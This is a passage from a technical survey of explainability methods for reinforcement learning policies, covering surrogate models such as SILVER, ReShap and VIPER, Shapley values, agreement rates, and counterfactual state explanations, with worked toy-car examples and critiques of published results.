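Mapping a trained network can take thousands of slices, and the reader still has to infer a rule from the pictures. A surrogate is a simpler model, usually a short formula or a decision tree, that imitates the policy and provides the rule directly.

### Fitting and scoring a surrogate

To fit a surrogate, one runs the policy, records each state and the action the policy took there, and trains the simpler model to predict the action from the state. A decision tree predicts the action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one variable with a threshold. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the variables for each action and picks the action with the largest sum.

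The usual score is the agreement rate, which many papers call fidelity. For a policy $\pi$, a surrogate $\hat\pi$ and a set $D$ of test states, it is

$$F(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

How often a surrogate agrees with the policy depends on the test states. For example, the two-second rule, "brake when $d < 2v$", can serve as a surrogate for the car that brakes when $2v - d + 20w$ is above 0. Over gaps up to 100 metres and closing speeds up to 20 m/s, the two agree in 100 per cent of states on a dry road and 80 per cent on a soaked one. If the test states spread the wetness evenly between 0 and 1, they agree in 90 per cent. An agreement rate therefore means little without a description of the test states.

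A surrogate's score needs a baseline. The car doesn't brake in 80 per cent of the dry-road slice, so a surrogate that always predicts no braking scores 80 per cent there.

The type of surrogate affects what the reader sees. A tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only approximate the slanted line $d = 2v$ with a staircase. A single step, braking under 20 metres at any speed, agrees with the car in 90 per cent of the dry-road slice. Ten steps raise the agreement to 99 per cent, but the tree then needs about 19 tests. A reader might conclude that the car divides its speed into ten bands, when the bands come from the tree.

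### Shapley values

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) proposes SILVER, a method that first looks for states on the decision boundary, then fits a surrogate formula to those states rather than to all the recorded ones. To find them, it uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the state variables, and the earnings are the policy's output.

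Let $u(C)$ be the average output of the policy when we know only the variables in a set $C$ and average over the states that the policy visits with those values. The Shapley value of variable $i$, out of $n$ variables in the set $N$, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(C \cup \{i\}) - u(C)\big].$$

We reveal the variables one at a time, note how much the average output changes when we reveal variable $i$, and average this change over every possible order.

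Suppose the car visits only four states, equally often and all on a dry road, with a gap of 10 or 30 metres and a closing speed of 4 or 10 m/s. Count braking as 1 and not braking as 0. The car brakes only when the gap is 10 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the average output is 1/4. In that state, revealing the gap before the speed raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, and revealing it after the speed raises the average from 1/2 to 1. The gap's Shapley value is the mean of these two increases, 3/8.

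| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Action | Margin | Value for gap | Value for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | brake | 10 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 4 | don't brake | 2 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| 30 | 10 | don't brake | 10 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| 30 | 4 | don't brake | 22 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

In every row the values add up to the action minus the average action, so they total 3/4 for braking and −1/4 for not braking. This always holds for Shapley values, and it matters for SILVER below.

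Shapley values are easy to misread as a policy's reasons for acting. Suppose again that drivers leave larger gaps in the rain, so that the wetness is always $w = d/100$. Because the wetness then determines the gap, the formula gives the two variables equal credit, even if the policy doesn't use wetness. The result depends heavily on how one fills in the unknown variables, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), whose approach SILVER follows, argues that earlier uses in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete. The computation is also slow, because 16 variables have 65,536 subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes this as an obstacle and offers a faster approximation.

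### SILVER

SILVER computes the Shapley values of every sampled state and treats them as a vector $\Phi_s = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_n)$. It then sorts the vectors into clusters, one per action, with k-means, a standard algorithm that keeps each vector close to the centre of its cluster. For each pair of clusters, with centres $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, it picks the sampled vector that comes nearest to being equally far from both:

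$$X_{ij} = \arg\min_{X \in \{\Phi_s\}} \Big|\, \|X - \mu_i\|^2 - \|X - \mu_j\|^2 \,\Big|.$$

(Li and colleagues print this without the absolute value, but that version would select the vector furthest to one side. A later version of the algorithm includes the absolute value.) SILVER stores every state with its vector, so it can look up the state that $X_{ij}$ came from. Finally, it fits a linear formula to these states.

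Li and colleagues tried it on two small control tasks, with networks trained by three standard algorithms called DQN, PPO and A2C. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. For the DQN network, SILVER's rule is to push left when

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018 > 0,$$

and otherwise right, where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ the pole's angle, and a dot marks a rate of change. It makes sense: roughly, push towards the side the pole is falling to. All three surrogates earned the maximum score of 500 over ten episodes.

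A surrogate's high score at balancing a pole shows that it is a good controller, but is weak evidence that it matches the network, since many rules balance a pole. On a similar task, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, got a perfect score from a decision tree with a single test.

In the other task, MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Li and colleagues report that the surrogates for PPO and A2C outscored their networks and that the one for DQN did slightly worse. But the printed formulas for PPO and A2C don't fit the reported scores. The car's velocity never exceeds 0.07 in the standard version of the task, and at such speeds both formulas give "push right" at every position, which never gets the car out. Either Li and colleagues rescaled the variables first or these aren't the formulas they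 ran. Readers can spot this mismatch more easily in a formula than in a network.

The printed algorithm is also incomplete, because it picks only one point for each pair of actions. With two actions, that gives a single point, which can't determine a formula in four variables. Li and colleagues show several boundary points per network, so their program presumably kept more.

### More actions

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) extends SILVER to video games. Qian and colleagues use a neural network to compress the screen into 16 numbers and collect 1,000 episodes per trained policy. With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters at once, so its position no longer indicates which action the policy takes there. They therefore run the policy once on each chosen state and use its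 action as the label. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labelled states.

With $k$ actions there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so one boundary point per pair gives 36 points for the 9 actions of MsPacman and 153 for the 18 of RoadRunner. That is very little data for imitating a policy with 16 input variables.

The agreement rate was not a reliable guide to the game score. In MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with its PPO policy 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with its DQN policy only 54.7 per cent of the time but outscored it. This can happen because several of the 18 actions may have the same effect in a given state, and the agreement rate counts a harmless difference as an error. It also gives a fatal mistake no more weight than any other.

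### Are the points on the boundary?

At a point equally far from two cluster centres, the policy is not necessarily equally likely to choose either action, although Li and colleagues say it is. In the four-state car, for example, k-means puts the braking state in one cluster and the other three in another, with centres at $(3/8, 3/8)$ and $(-1/8, -1/8)$. The squared distances to the two centres then differ by exactly 1/2 for all four states, so SILVER's criterion doesn't distinguish between them, even though their margins range from 2 to 22.

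The example is unusually symmetrical, but the cause is general. A deterministic policy's Shapley values add up to the action minus the average action, so the total is the same in every state with the same action, however close the state is to a change of action. Li and colleagues prove that all states lie at the same distance from their boundary surface, and present this as a strength. (The surface has to lie midway between the two totals, but the printed formula puts it elsewhere, apparently by mistake.) If all states are equally far from the surface, none of them marks the boundary. With less symmetrical data, the clustering will still select some state, but only because of how the credit is divided among the variables.

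Using action probabilities helps somewhat, because a state where braking and not braking are equally likely then has a total halfway between that of a state where the policy is certain to brake and that of one where it is certain not to. But the distances to the centres still depend on how the total is divided, so a state where one action is much more likely can be equally far from both centres.

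The published data give another reason for doubt. Qian and colleagues list the first ten MsPacman boundary points for DQN with their action labels. If the list follows the algorithm's order, each of the first eight points pairs the same cluster with a different one. If each cluster also stood for its own action and each point lay between its two actions, only the shared cluster's action could label more than one of these points. But action 6 labels four of them and action 7 labels three, so at least two of the eight have a label that matches neither of their clusters.

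(The same list contains Shapley values as large as 362.5. A Shapley value can't exceed the range of the output it divides up, which is 1 for a probability and 8 for an action number from 0 to 8. These values must describe something else, perhaps the network's raw scores.)

The algorithm could check whether the policy's action switches near each point, but it doesn't. It runs the policy only once per point, and showing a switch takes at least two nearby states with different actions. One could look for such a pair by changing each variable slightly, or by running the halving search from the previous section between two recorded states with different actions.

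Even perfect boundary points would make poor training data on their own. On the car's boundary the score is exactly 0, so the tie rule labels every such state "don't brake". A tree fitted to those labels would predict "don't brake" everywhere. It needs examples from both sides of the boundary to learn which side means "brake".

### Fitting all visited states

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, drop the selection of boundary points. They run the policy for 1,000 episodes and fit the surrogate to every state visited, labelled with the action taken. They still compute Shapley values, but only to comment on the result. Their stated reasons are that distances between clusters don't work as labels when there are many actions, and that the full set of visited states reflects what the agent actually does. This provides much more data, with 173,506 states in one MsPacman recording compared with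 36 boundary points.

The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its policy's return. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a spacecraft softly.

| Task and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
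| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as ordered quantities, although they are only labels. It predicts a number and rounds it, so 6.76 becomes action 7. If the evidence is split between actions 2 and 8, the surrogate may choose action 5.

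The A2C policies for the two video games are missing because each took the same action in every recorded state. A tree with no tests matches such a policy 100 per cent of the time. The MsPacman PPO policy used only four of its nine actions. Four actions have at most six boundaries between them, and a single action has none, but SILVER's procedure would look for 36 boundary points in either case.

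On LunarLander with DQN, the tree agreed with the policy in 78.0 per cent of states and logistic regression in 73.0 per cent, but logistic regression achieved over four times the tree's return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. This is sensible for choosing a controller, but agreement should come first for an explanation, because a surrogate that achieves twice the policy's return is clearly doing something the policy doesn't.

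The only direct comparison between ReShap and SILVER is on CartPole, where they performed about equally well. The comparison uses SILVER formulas identical to those Li and colleagues had published for their own networks, but ReShap formulas from newly trained networks, so the two sets probably describe different policies. For PPO, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and its rate of change equal weight, while ReShap's gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the rate of change. Both formulas balance the pole, so a reader can't tell from their scores which weighting, if either, matches a particular network.

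Some of the trees' tests, such as "is feature 13 at most 0.81?", are easy to follow but don't show what the agent responds to on the screen. The LunarLander trees are more informative because they test physical quantities such as the speed of descent. But all the printed trees stop after three levels of tests, while the scores are for the full trees. A three-level tree can lead to at most eight different actions, so it can't include all 18 of RoadRunner's.

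### States the surrogate reaches

Even if the surrogate is fitted to every state the policy visits, it will visit other states when it acts. Suppose the car closes in at 10 m/s on a dry road and always brakes when the gap is just under 20 metres. Its recordings contain no state with a gap of 5 metres at that speed. A surrogate that brakes a little late can end up in that state, for which it has no training data.

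Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to deal with this. VIPER first runs the network and fits a tree to the results. In each later round it runs the latest tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these labelled states to the data and fits a new tree. After the last round it keeps the tree that performed best. If a tree brakes late, the data for the next tree includes the states that followed.

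VIPER also gives more weight to states where mistakes are costly. It resamples the data in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the network's expected return from state $s$ minus the return if it first took the worst action there. States where every action leads to much the same result hardly count.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that a surrogate can agree with the best policy in most states and still earn nothing. The best policy walks left and, just before the end, steps down into a side room worth $T$ points. The right end of the corridor is worth slightly less, and the left end is worth nothing. Each policy makes ten decisions. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the best policy in nine of the ten states it visits, but it misses the side room and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right agrees in only one of its ten states but earns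 almost the maximum.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On a version of the game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes (tests and endings together), against 7,967 for an otherwise similar method that counts all mistakes equally. As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, VIPER still doesn't find the smallest tree for a given performance. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes, which a person could read one by one but not grasp as a whole.

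*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) weights actions by how much better they are than the policy's average and adds a penalty for departing from the policy's own choices. Methods like this and VIPER let the surrogate disagree with the policy where doing so reduces return only slightly. The surrogate therefore performs better for its size, but it is a less reliable guide to what the original policy does in a particular state, especially when the choice of action there has little effect on return.

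Someone might still hope that a high enough agreement rate would settle how the surrogate behaves over time. Suppose it agrees with the policy in 95 per cent of states and that disagreements are independent from step to step. The chance of getting through 100 steps without one is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6 per cent. For an even chance, the agreement rate would have to be about 99.3 per cent. Real disagreements aren't independent. They may cluster in a few situations that most runs never meet, in which case many runs will match perfectly. Or one disagreement may lead to unfamiliar states and more disagreements. A single rate can't distinguish these cases, nor can it tell whether a disagreement causes a crash or makes no difference. A conduct claim about the surrogate needs runs of the surrogate, and even these can miss rare failures. In a simplified Pong, VIPER's 31-node tree played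 perfectly when Bastani and colleagues ran it, but a search by an automated solver then found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which its paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The original network didn't fail there.

### Using the surrogate instead

Using the surrogate in place of the policy addresses much of this. People can then read the rule that is used to choose actions, and its agreement with the old network no longer matters. Bastani and colleagues built VIPER for this purpose. Their tree for the simplified Pong shows the benefit, because they found the part of it responsible for the misses and repaired it by adding one test at the top.

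One could also train a readable policy directly, which Saulières lists separately from surrogates, but imitating a network is often easier. When Bastani and colleagues trained a tree-based policy directly on the pole-balancing task, it scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, while VIPER's trees reached 200.

The loss in return from deploying the tree instead of the network varies. The running robot's tree earned 4,014 points to the network's 4,189, but the LunarLander tree for DQN kept less than half of its policy's return. People must also be able to read the whole tree that runs, so printing only three levels of it isn't enough. In the video games, the surrogates take their 16 inputs from a neural network, so replacing the policy with a tree would still leave an unreadable network computing the tree's inputs. A replacement also can't explain what the original policy has already done.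 If the old network caused an accident, investigators need to know what that network does in the states leading up to it, and the surrogate is reliable for this only to the extent that it agrees with the network in those states.

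## Finding a changed state in which the policy acts differently

An investigator explaining a single decision may not need a surrogate. They can query the policy itself and search for the smallest change to the state that makes it act differently. This search is easy when the policy has a few meaningful inputs, but deciding what "smallest" means is hard. If the policy plays from images, even producing a changed state that looks like the game takes several extra networks.

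### Choosing a distance

The car brakes when its score, $2v - d + 20w$, is above 0. At $d = 30$ metres and $v = 10$ m/s on a dry road ($w = 0$), the score is −10, so the car does not brake.

Suppose the road has to stay dry, so the boundary is the line $d = 2v$. If we plot the gap in metres against the speed in m/s and measure with a ruler, the shortest route to the line meets it at a right angle. That means adding 2 m/s for every metre we take off the gap. After taking off $t$ metres, the score is

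$$2(10 + 2t) - (30 - t) = -10 + 5t,$$

which reaches 0 at $t = 2$, i.e. at a gap of 28 metres and a closing speed of 14 m/s. The car brakes just past that point, so the explanation is mostly about speed.

Recording speed in km/h gives a different answer. A change of 1 m/s then counts as 3.6 units, so changes in speed are penalised more heavily, and the nearest boundary point moves to about 22.4 metres and 11.2 m/s. The explanation is now mostly about the gap. If we return to m/s and let the wetness change too, the whole range from dry to soaked counts as one unit, the same as one metre of gap. The search then makes the road about half wet and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

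| What may change, and in which units | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Wetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in m, speed in m/s | 28.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Gap in m, speed in km/h | 22.4 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Gap in m, speed in m/s, wetness from 0 to 1 | 29.98 | 10.05 | 0.49 |

All three answers are correct for the same car. The policy determines which states are valid counterfactuals, but the reader sees only those that the explainer's distance measure selects. "The car didn't brake because the road was dry" is therefore a poor reading of the third row, since the emphasis on the road comes from the units.

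Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that variable typically varies in the data. Choosing km/h or m/s then makes no difference, but the explanation now depends on the data. They measure variation by the median distance from the median, which is 0 for wetness if more than half of the recorded roads were dry. Any change in wetness then counts as infinitely large, so the explanation will never include one, however strongly the car's braking depends on wetness.

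Sometimes more than one changed state is tied for nearest. Suppose we measure distance by adding up the changes, counting each m/s as two units and each metre as one. Shortening the gap by 10 metres is then a distance of 10 units, and so is raising the speed by 5 m/s or making any mixture of the two changes that reaches the boundary. A program will return one of these infinitely many answers, depending on where it starts.

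Two equally close counterfactuals can also give opposite messages. One of the earlier cars brakes at gaps under 10 metres and again from 15 to 20, but not in between. At 12.5 metres, "it would have braked if the gap had been shorter" and "it would have braked if the gap had been longer" are equally good answers, and a reader who gets only one of them will misunderstand how the car behaves. A search has this problem if its answer changes abruptly when one repeats it from another starting point or with a slightly different distance measure. It's then better to report several answers. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, ask for this with image classifiers, on the grounds that a classifier often relies on several features at once, and they score methods on how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ.

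### Searching without a formula

A neural network has no line to drop a perpendicular onto. The usual approach, which Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives as the common form for classifiers, is to combine closeness and the desired outcome in one sum. For a policy it would be

$$\min_{s'} \ \text{distance}(s, s') + c \cdot \text{distance}'\big(\pi(s'), a'\big),$$

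where $a'$ is the action we want and $c$ says how much getting it matters compared with staying close. A program can follow the slope of this sum downhill from the actual state.

A search that trades off distance against the policy's score can stop before the action changes. For the car on a dry road, suppose the search minimizes the squared distance plus $c$ times the squared score, which pulls the score towards 0. With $c = 1$ it ends at 28.3 metres and 13.3 m/s, where the score is −1.7 and the car still doesn't brake. With $c = 10$ the score is −0.2, and no finite $c$ gets it to 0. The search has converged, but its result is not a valid counterfactual. If the search aims for a score of 1 instead, with $c = 10$ it ends at about 0.8 and the car brakes. Rounding can also make a valid answer invalid. If the search finds 19.96 metres and this is reported as "20.0 metres", the car does not brake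 in the reported state. Running the policy once on the state exactly as reported catches both errors.

The search is harder with images, because changing thousands of pixels independently nearly always produces a screen the game could not draw. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried an existing method that edits pixels and got screens that were either identical to the original or full of "snow". They therefore trained networks to generate the changed screen.

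### Drawing the changed screen

Olson and colleagues split the trained agent into two parts. The first part, $A$, turns the input into a code $z$ of 256 numbers, and the second, the last layer, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. They then train more networks around the agent.

An encoder $E$ compresses a screen into 16 numbers, and a generator $G$ redraws the screen from those 16 numbers and the action probabilities. To stop the generator from ignoring the probabilities, Olson and colleagues use the same method as the LCIP maps. They train a discriminator to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and train the encoder to keep those predictions uncertain. If this works, the 16 numbers describe whatever is irrelevant to the action, and the generator has to get the rest from the probabilities.

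The next question is which probabilities to feed in. Giving the desired action a probability of 1 and the others 0 produces poor pictures, because the agent rarely outputs anything like that. Olson and colleagues look for a realistic alternative near the agent's actual code. They train a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks $E_w$ and $D_w$ that compress $z$ to 128 numbers and restore it, in a way that leaves few "holes" where a code corresponds to nothing sensible. The search is then

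$$\min_{z_w} \ \| z_w - E_w(A(s)) \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \, \pi\big(D_w(z_w), a\big) = a',$$

which they soften into a sum like the one above. The finished counterfactual is $G\big(E(s), \pi(D_w(z_w))\big)$.

One example that a person can understand at a glance comes from Q\*bert, a game where the player hops between the cubes of a pyramid to change their colour. In the generated screen, the cube up and to the right is already coloured, and the agent would go up and to the left instead.

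The method needs access to the agent's layers and a great deal of recorded play. Olson and colleagues used 25 million steps, though they say that a tenth of that gave meaningful results. It also leaves several choices to the person using it. If the discriminator's part of the training has a low weight, the changes are almost invisible, and if it has a high weight, the screens become distorted. Olson and colleagues used a weight of 50 for most agents and doubled it for one deliberately flawed agent to make its changes easier to see. The method searches for the nearest code that leads to a given action, but for each screen in their user study they picked the alternative action that moved the code furthest, because the action that moved it least often changed the picture little or not at all.

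A bigger problem is that the constraint applies to the code, not to the finished screen. The procedure never runs the agent on that screen to see what it does.

### Translating between action regions

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) adapts programs that translate one kind of picture into another, such as photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, while keeping the background. It treats each of the policy's action regions as a kind of picture, so the task is, for example, to translate a screen on which the agent goes left into one on which it goes right.

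They use an existing design called StarGAN, in which a single generator $G(s, a')$ handles every target action. A second network judges each screen in two ways: whether it is real or generated, and which action goes with it. The generator's training combines three aims. The judge should take the new screen for a real one, it should assign the screen to the desired action, and translating the screen back should restore the original. The last aim keeps

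$$\| s - G(G(s, a'), a) \|_1$$

small, where $a$ is the original action, and it discourages the generator from changing things that have nothing to do with the action.

This method needs only recorded screens with their actions, so it works for any policy one can run. To prepare the recordings, Huber and colleagues make the agent act at random a fifth of the time so that it reaches more varied states, then leave out the random actions. They also remove duplicates and balance the number of screens per action. Without this preparation, validity for one agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

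They compared the two methods on three agents for MsPacman and two for Space Invaders. One MsPacman agent was rewarded with the game's normal score, which gives the most points for eating ghosts that have turned blue. Another was rewarded only for eating the pills that turn ghosts blue, and the third only for staying alive. The flawed Space Invaders agent gets no information about its own ship's position. In each pair of figures below, GANterfactual-RL comes first and Olson and colleagues' method second.

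| Agent | Validity (%) | Colour values left unchanged (%) | Seconds per screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, normal score | 59 / 28 | 73 / 33 | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| MsPacman, power pills | 49 / 20 | 70 / 32 | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| MsPacman, survival | 46 / 20 | 45 / 32 | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70 / 18 | 97 / 89 | 0.011 / 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53 / 17 | 96 / 94 | 0.011 / 0.020 |

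GANterfactual-RL is better on every measure, and faster because it generates a screen in one pass instead of searching. But between 30 and 54 per cent of its counterfactuals are still invalid, probably because the generator learns to produce screens that the judge accepts, and the judge only approximates which action the policy would choose for a screen. Where the judge and the policy differ, a screen can be accepted without changing the agent's action.

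For four of the five agents, the older method's success rate is within about a percentage point of chance. The agents have five actions in MsPacman and six in Space Invaders. If every action were the target equally often and the agent's response were unrelated to the target, the method would succeed 20 per cent of the time in MsPacman and 17 per cent in Space Invaders.

The test may cause part of the trouble. These agents take four successive frames as input, but both methods draw only one, and Huber and colleagues feed it to the agent four times over. The agent therefore sees a frozen scene, with no information about which way anything is moving. It could then change its action because of the freezing rather than the drawn change. A simple control is to freeze the original frame in the same way and count only the screens on which the agent still takes its original action.

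Closeness in pixels is also hard to interpret. Measured by the average change in colour, where 1 means an identical picture, GANterfactual-RL scores 0.995 to 0.998 and the older method 0.992 to 0.995. An unchanged copy of the original would get the best score but explain nothing. In a picture of 84 by 84 pixels, an object of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 0.35 per cent of the area, so removing a ghost barely affects the score, although it may greatly change the player's situation.

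All of this evidence comes from simple games. Saulières found only five methods that use counterfactual states. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games.

### States that provoke a chosen behaviour

One can also drop the starting state and ask for any state that makes the policy do something of interest. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play and then search the generator's code $x$ for the minimum of

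$$E(x) = T\big(\pi(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the generated state (with the generator's random noise left out of the notation), and $R$ keeps the code close to those the generator learned from. The user chooses $T$, which might reward states where braking has a high value, where even the best action has a low value, or where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. Nothing in the formula refers to an actual state, so the method doesn't explain any particular decision and is more like a targeted search for weaknesses.

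In the submarine game Seaquest, the player has to surface when oxygen runs low. Rupprecht and colleagues generated states in which their agent gave a high value to each action in turn. These states often showed low oxygen for every action, not just going up, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation.

They found a more worrying flaw in a simulated car that they had trained among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. When they searched for states to which the car's network assigned the lowest values, they found other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never an imminent collision with a person. They suspected that the network had not learned that hitting people is bad. To test this, they put the car among pedestrians who walked into the road while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

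In both cases the generated states suggested a hypothesis and running the agent confirmed it. The generated states couldn't have confirmed it alone, because a flaw in the generator could also have explained the absence of pedestrians from a few samples. Generators do miss things. When Rupprecht and colleagues let an agent play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones, it scored as well in Pong, but its score in Q\*bert fell from 64 to 31.

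### Screens the game could not produce

Generated states can show impossible situations. One of Olson and colleagues' Seaquest screens has two submarines, although the recordings never showed more than one. There was apparently evidence for two positions, and the generator drew a submarine at both. Saulières reproduces a counterfactual in which the agent would move Ms Pac-Man left, but Ms Pac-Man isn't on the screen. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappear even though the agent's action may depend on them.

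Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, their counterfactuals 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. They report that the difference between counterfactual and real screens was not statistically significant, but a gap of nearly a whole point is hardly evidence that the two are equally convincing. And people who have played a game for five minutes will notice blur more readily than a breach of the rules. Counting the submarines is a better test, and a program can do it. (Whether the game could get from the actual state to the changed one is a stricter question, which the next section takes up.)

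### Changes too small to see

In the most discussed failure, the changed state looks exactly like the original. Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny alterations that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Freiesleben points out that the search formula given earlier finds these just as well as it finds counterfactual explanations.

Freiesleben gives the example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. An applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She might also get it by claiming to have two more pets than she does. A search could return either, but the first is a useful explanation and the second is a way to fool the model. Freiesleben argues that only an adversarial example has to make the model wrong, and that only a counterfactual explanation has to be as close as possible to the original.

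Others see less of a formal difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent and think that a changed input is explanatory if the change means something to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which common methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their outputs can differ otherwise. These arguments are all chiefly about classifiers.

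Freiesleben's first property is difficult to apply to a policy, because states aren't labelled with a correct action. The natural substitute is to require that the new action be a mistake, meaning that it leads to a clearly lower return than the best action. By this standard, many imperceptible flips are harmless. When the toy car is travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road with a gap of 20.01 metres, shortening the gap by two centimetres makes it brake. This isn't a mistake, because the car has to start braking at some distance. In a game where several buttons have the same effect, a flip between them is also harmless.

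A tiny change that overturns a large margin is more suspicious, and in images a very small change to each pixel can be enough. Suppose a policy's score is a weighted sum of 7,056 pixels, and changing any pixel by one grey level shifts the score by 0.001, up or down. Changing every pixel by two levels out of 255, each in the right direction, shifts the score by about 14, which is enough to overturn a margin of 10, and nobody looking at the screen would notice. This is roughly one of the explanations of adversarial examples that Freiesleben reviews, and researchers dispute it. Another is that models learn patterns that do predict the right answer in their training data but that people don't use.

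One can reply that an adversarial flip is still a true and useful fact about the policy, and I think this is right as far as it goes. If a faint pattern of dots stops a car from braking, the manufacturer needs to know that, arguably more than it needs to know that the car brakes at 19 metres. If the account based on unnoticed patterns is correct, the flip may even expose something the policy relies on all the time. Freiesleben likewise says that examining a model's failures deepens our understanding of it.

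The caption on a generated screen can be wrong even when the change in the agent's action is real. Suppose the screen shows a MsPacman ghost slightly faded, along with some invisible noise, and the agent turns right instead of left. People will conclude that the agent was avoiding the ghost, but the noise alone may have changed the action. Olson and colleagues warn that the probability of the new action doesn't help here, because it can be high both for adversarial examples and for screens that are obviously fake. A better test is to run the agent on two screens, one with the ghost cleanly removed and no noise, and the other with the noise added to the original screen. If only the noise changes the action, the accurate caption is "the agent is sensitive to this noise", with no mention of the ghost.

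### Isolated pockets

A counterfactual can also mislead when the change is easy to see. A network might imitate the toy car but also brake, for no good reason, at gaps between 34.0 and 34.3 metres on a dry road at 10 m/s. If only the gap may change, the braking state nearest to a 30-metre gap is at 34 metres, which is 4 metres away, while the proper boundary is 10 metres away. A correct search will report that the car would have braked if the vehicle ahead had been further away.

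Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) study this problem in classifiers in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. The state at 34 metres is not justified, because any path that changes only the gap must pass through gaps where the car doesn't brake before it reaches the ordinary braking states.

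They also give a test for how common such pockets are near a particular input. It finds the nearest correctly classified training example of another class and samples many points that are at least as close to the input. It then links neighbouring points of that class into chains. If a chain doesn't include a training example, its points are provisionally unjustified, and the test searches a wider area for a longer path connecting them to one. In one demonstration, a classifier made of three small decision trees had such a pocket even though it was right on 98 per cent of the test data.

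Applying the test to a policy requires replacing the training examples with recorded states in which the policy took the other action. Suppose the nearest recorded braking state for our imitation car is at 18 metres. The test then samples gaps between 18 and 42 metres. Of 1,000 samples, about 83 fall in the ordinary braking region and 12 or 13 in the pocket, so roughly 13 per cent of the possible counterfactuals are unjustified. With only 100 samples, there is about a 28 per cent chance that no sample would land in the pocket.

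Laugel and colleagues designed the test for data with few variables, and chaining random samples together is impractical in a space of thousands of pixels. A policy's recorded actions also aren't known to be correct, so a connection to them shows only that the counterfactual belongs to the policy's usual behaviour, which may itself be wrong. Unjustified counterfactuals are still worth keeping because they can reveal faults. If a car brakes for no reason at 34 metres, that fault should be fixed, even if it doesn't help explain why the car didn't brake at 30.

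### Three conditions for a faithful counterfactual

Bender and colleagues state three conditions that a faithful counterfactual for an image classifier should meet. It should be a realistic image, realistic images very close to it should get the same new class, and the change from the original should be perpendicular to the decision boundary. They propose these conditions only for classifiers, but the toy car gives a quick idea of how well they would work for policies.

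The realism condition still applies if it means that the environment can produce the changed state. The policy's own recordings aren't enough to determine this, because a careful car may never reach a gap of 5 metres at 10 m/s even though that state is possible.

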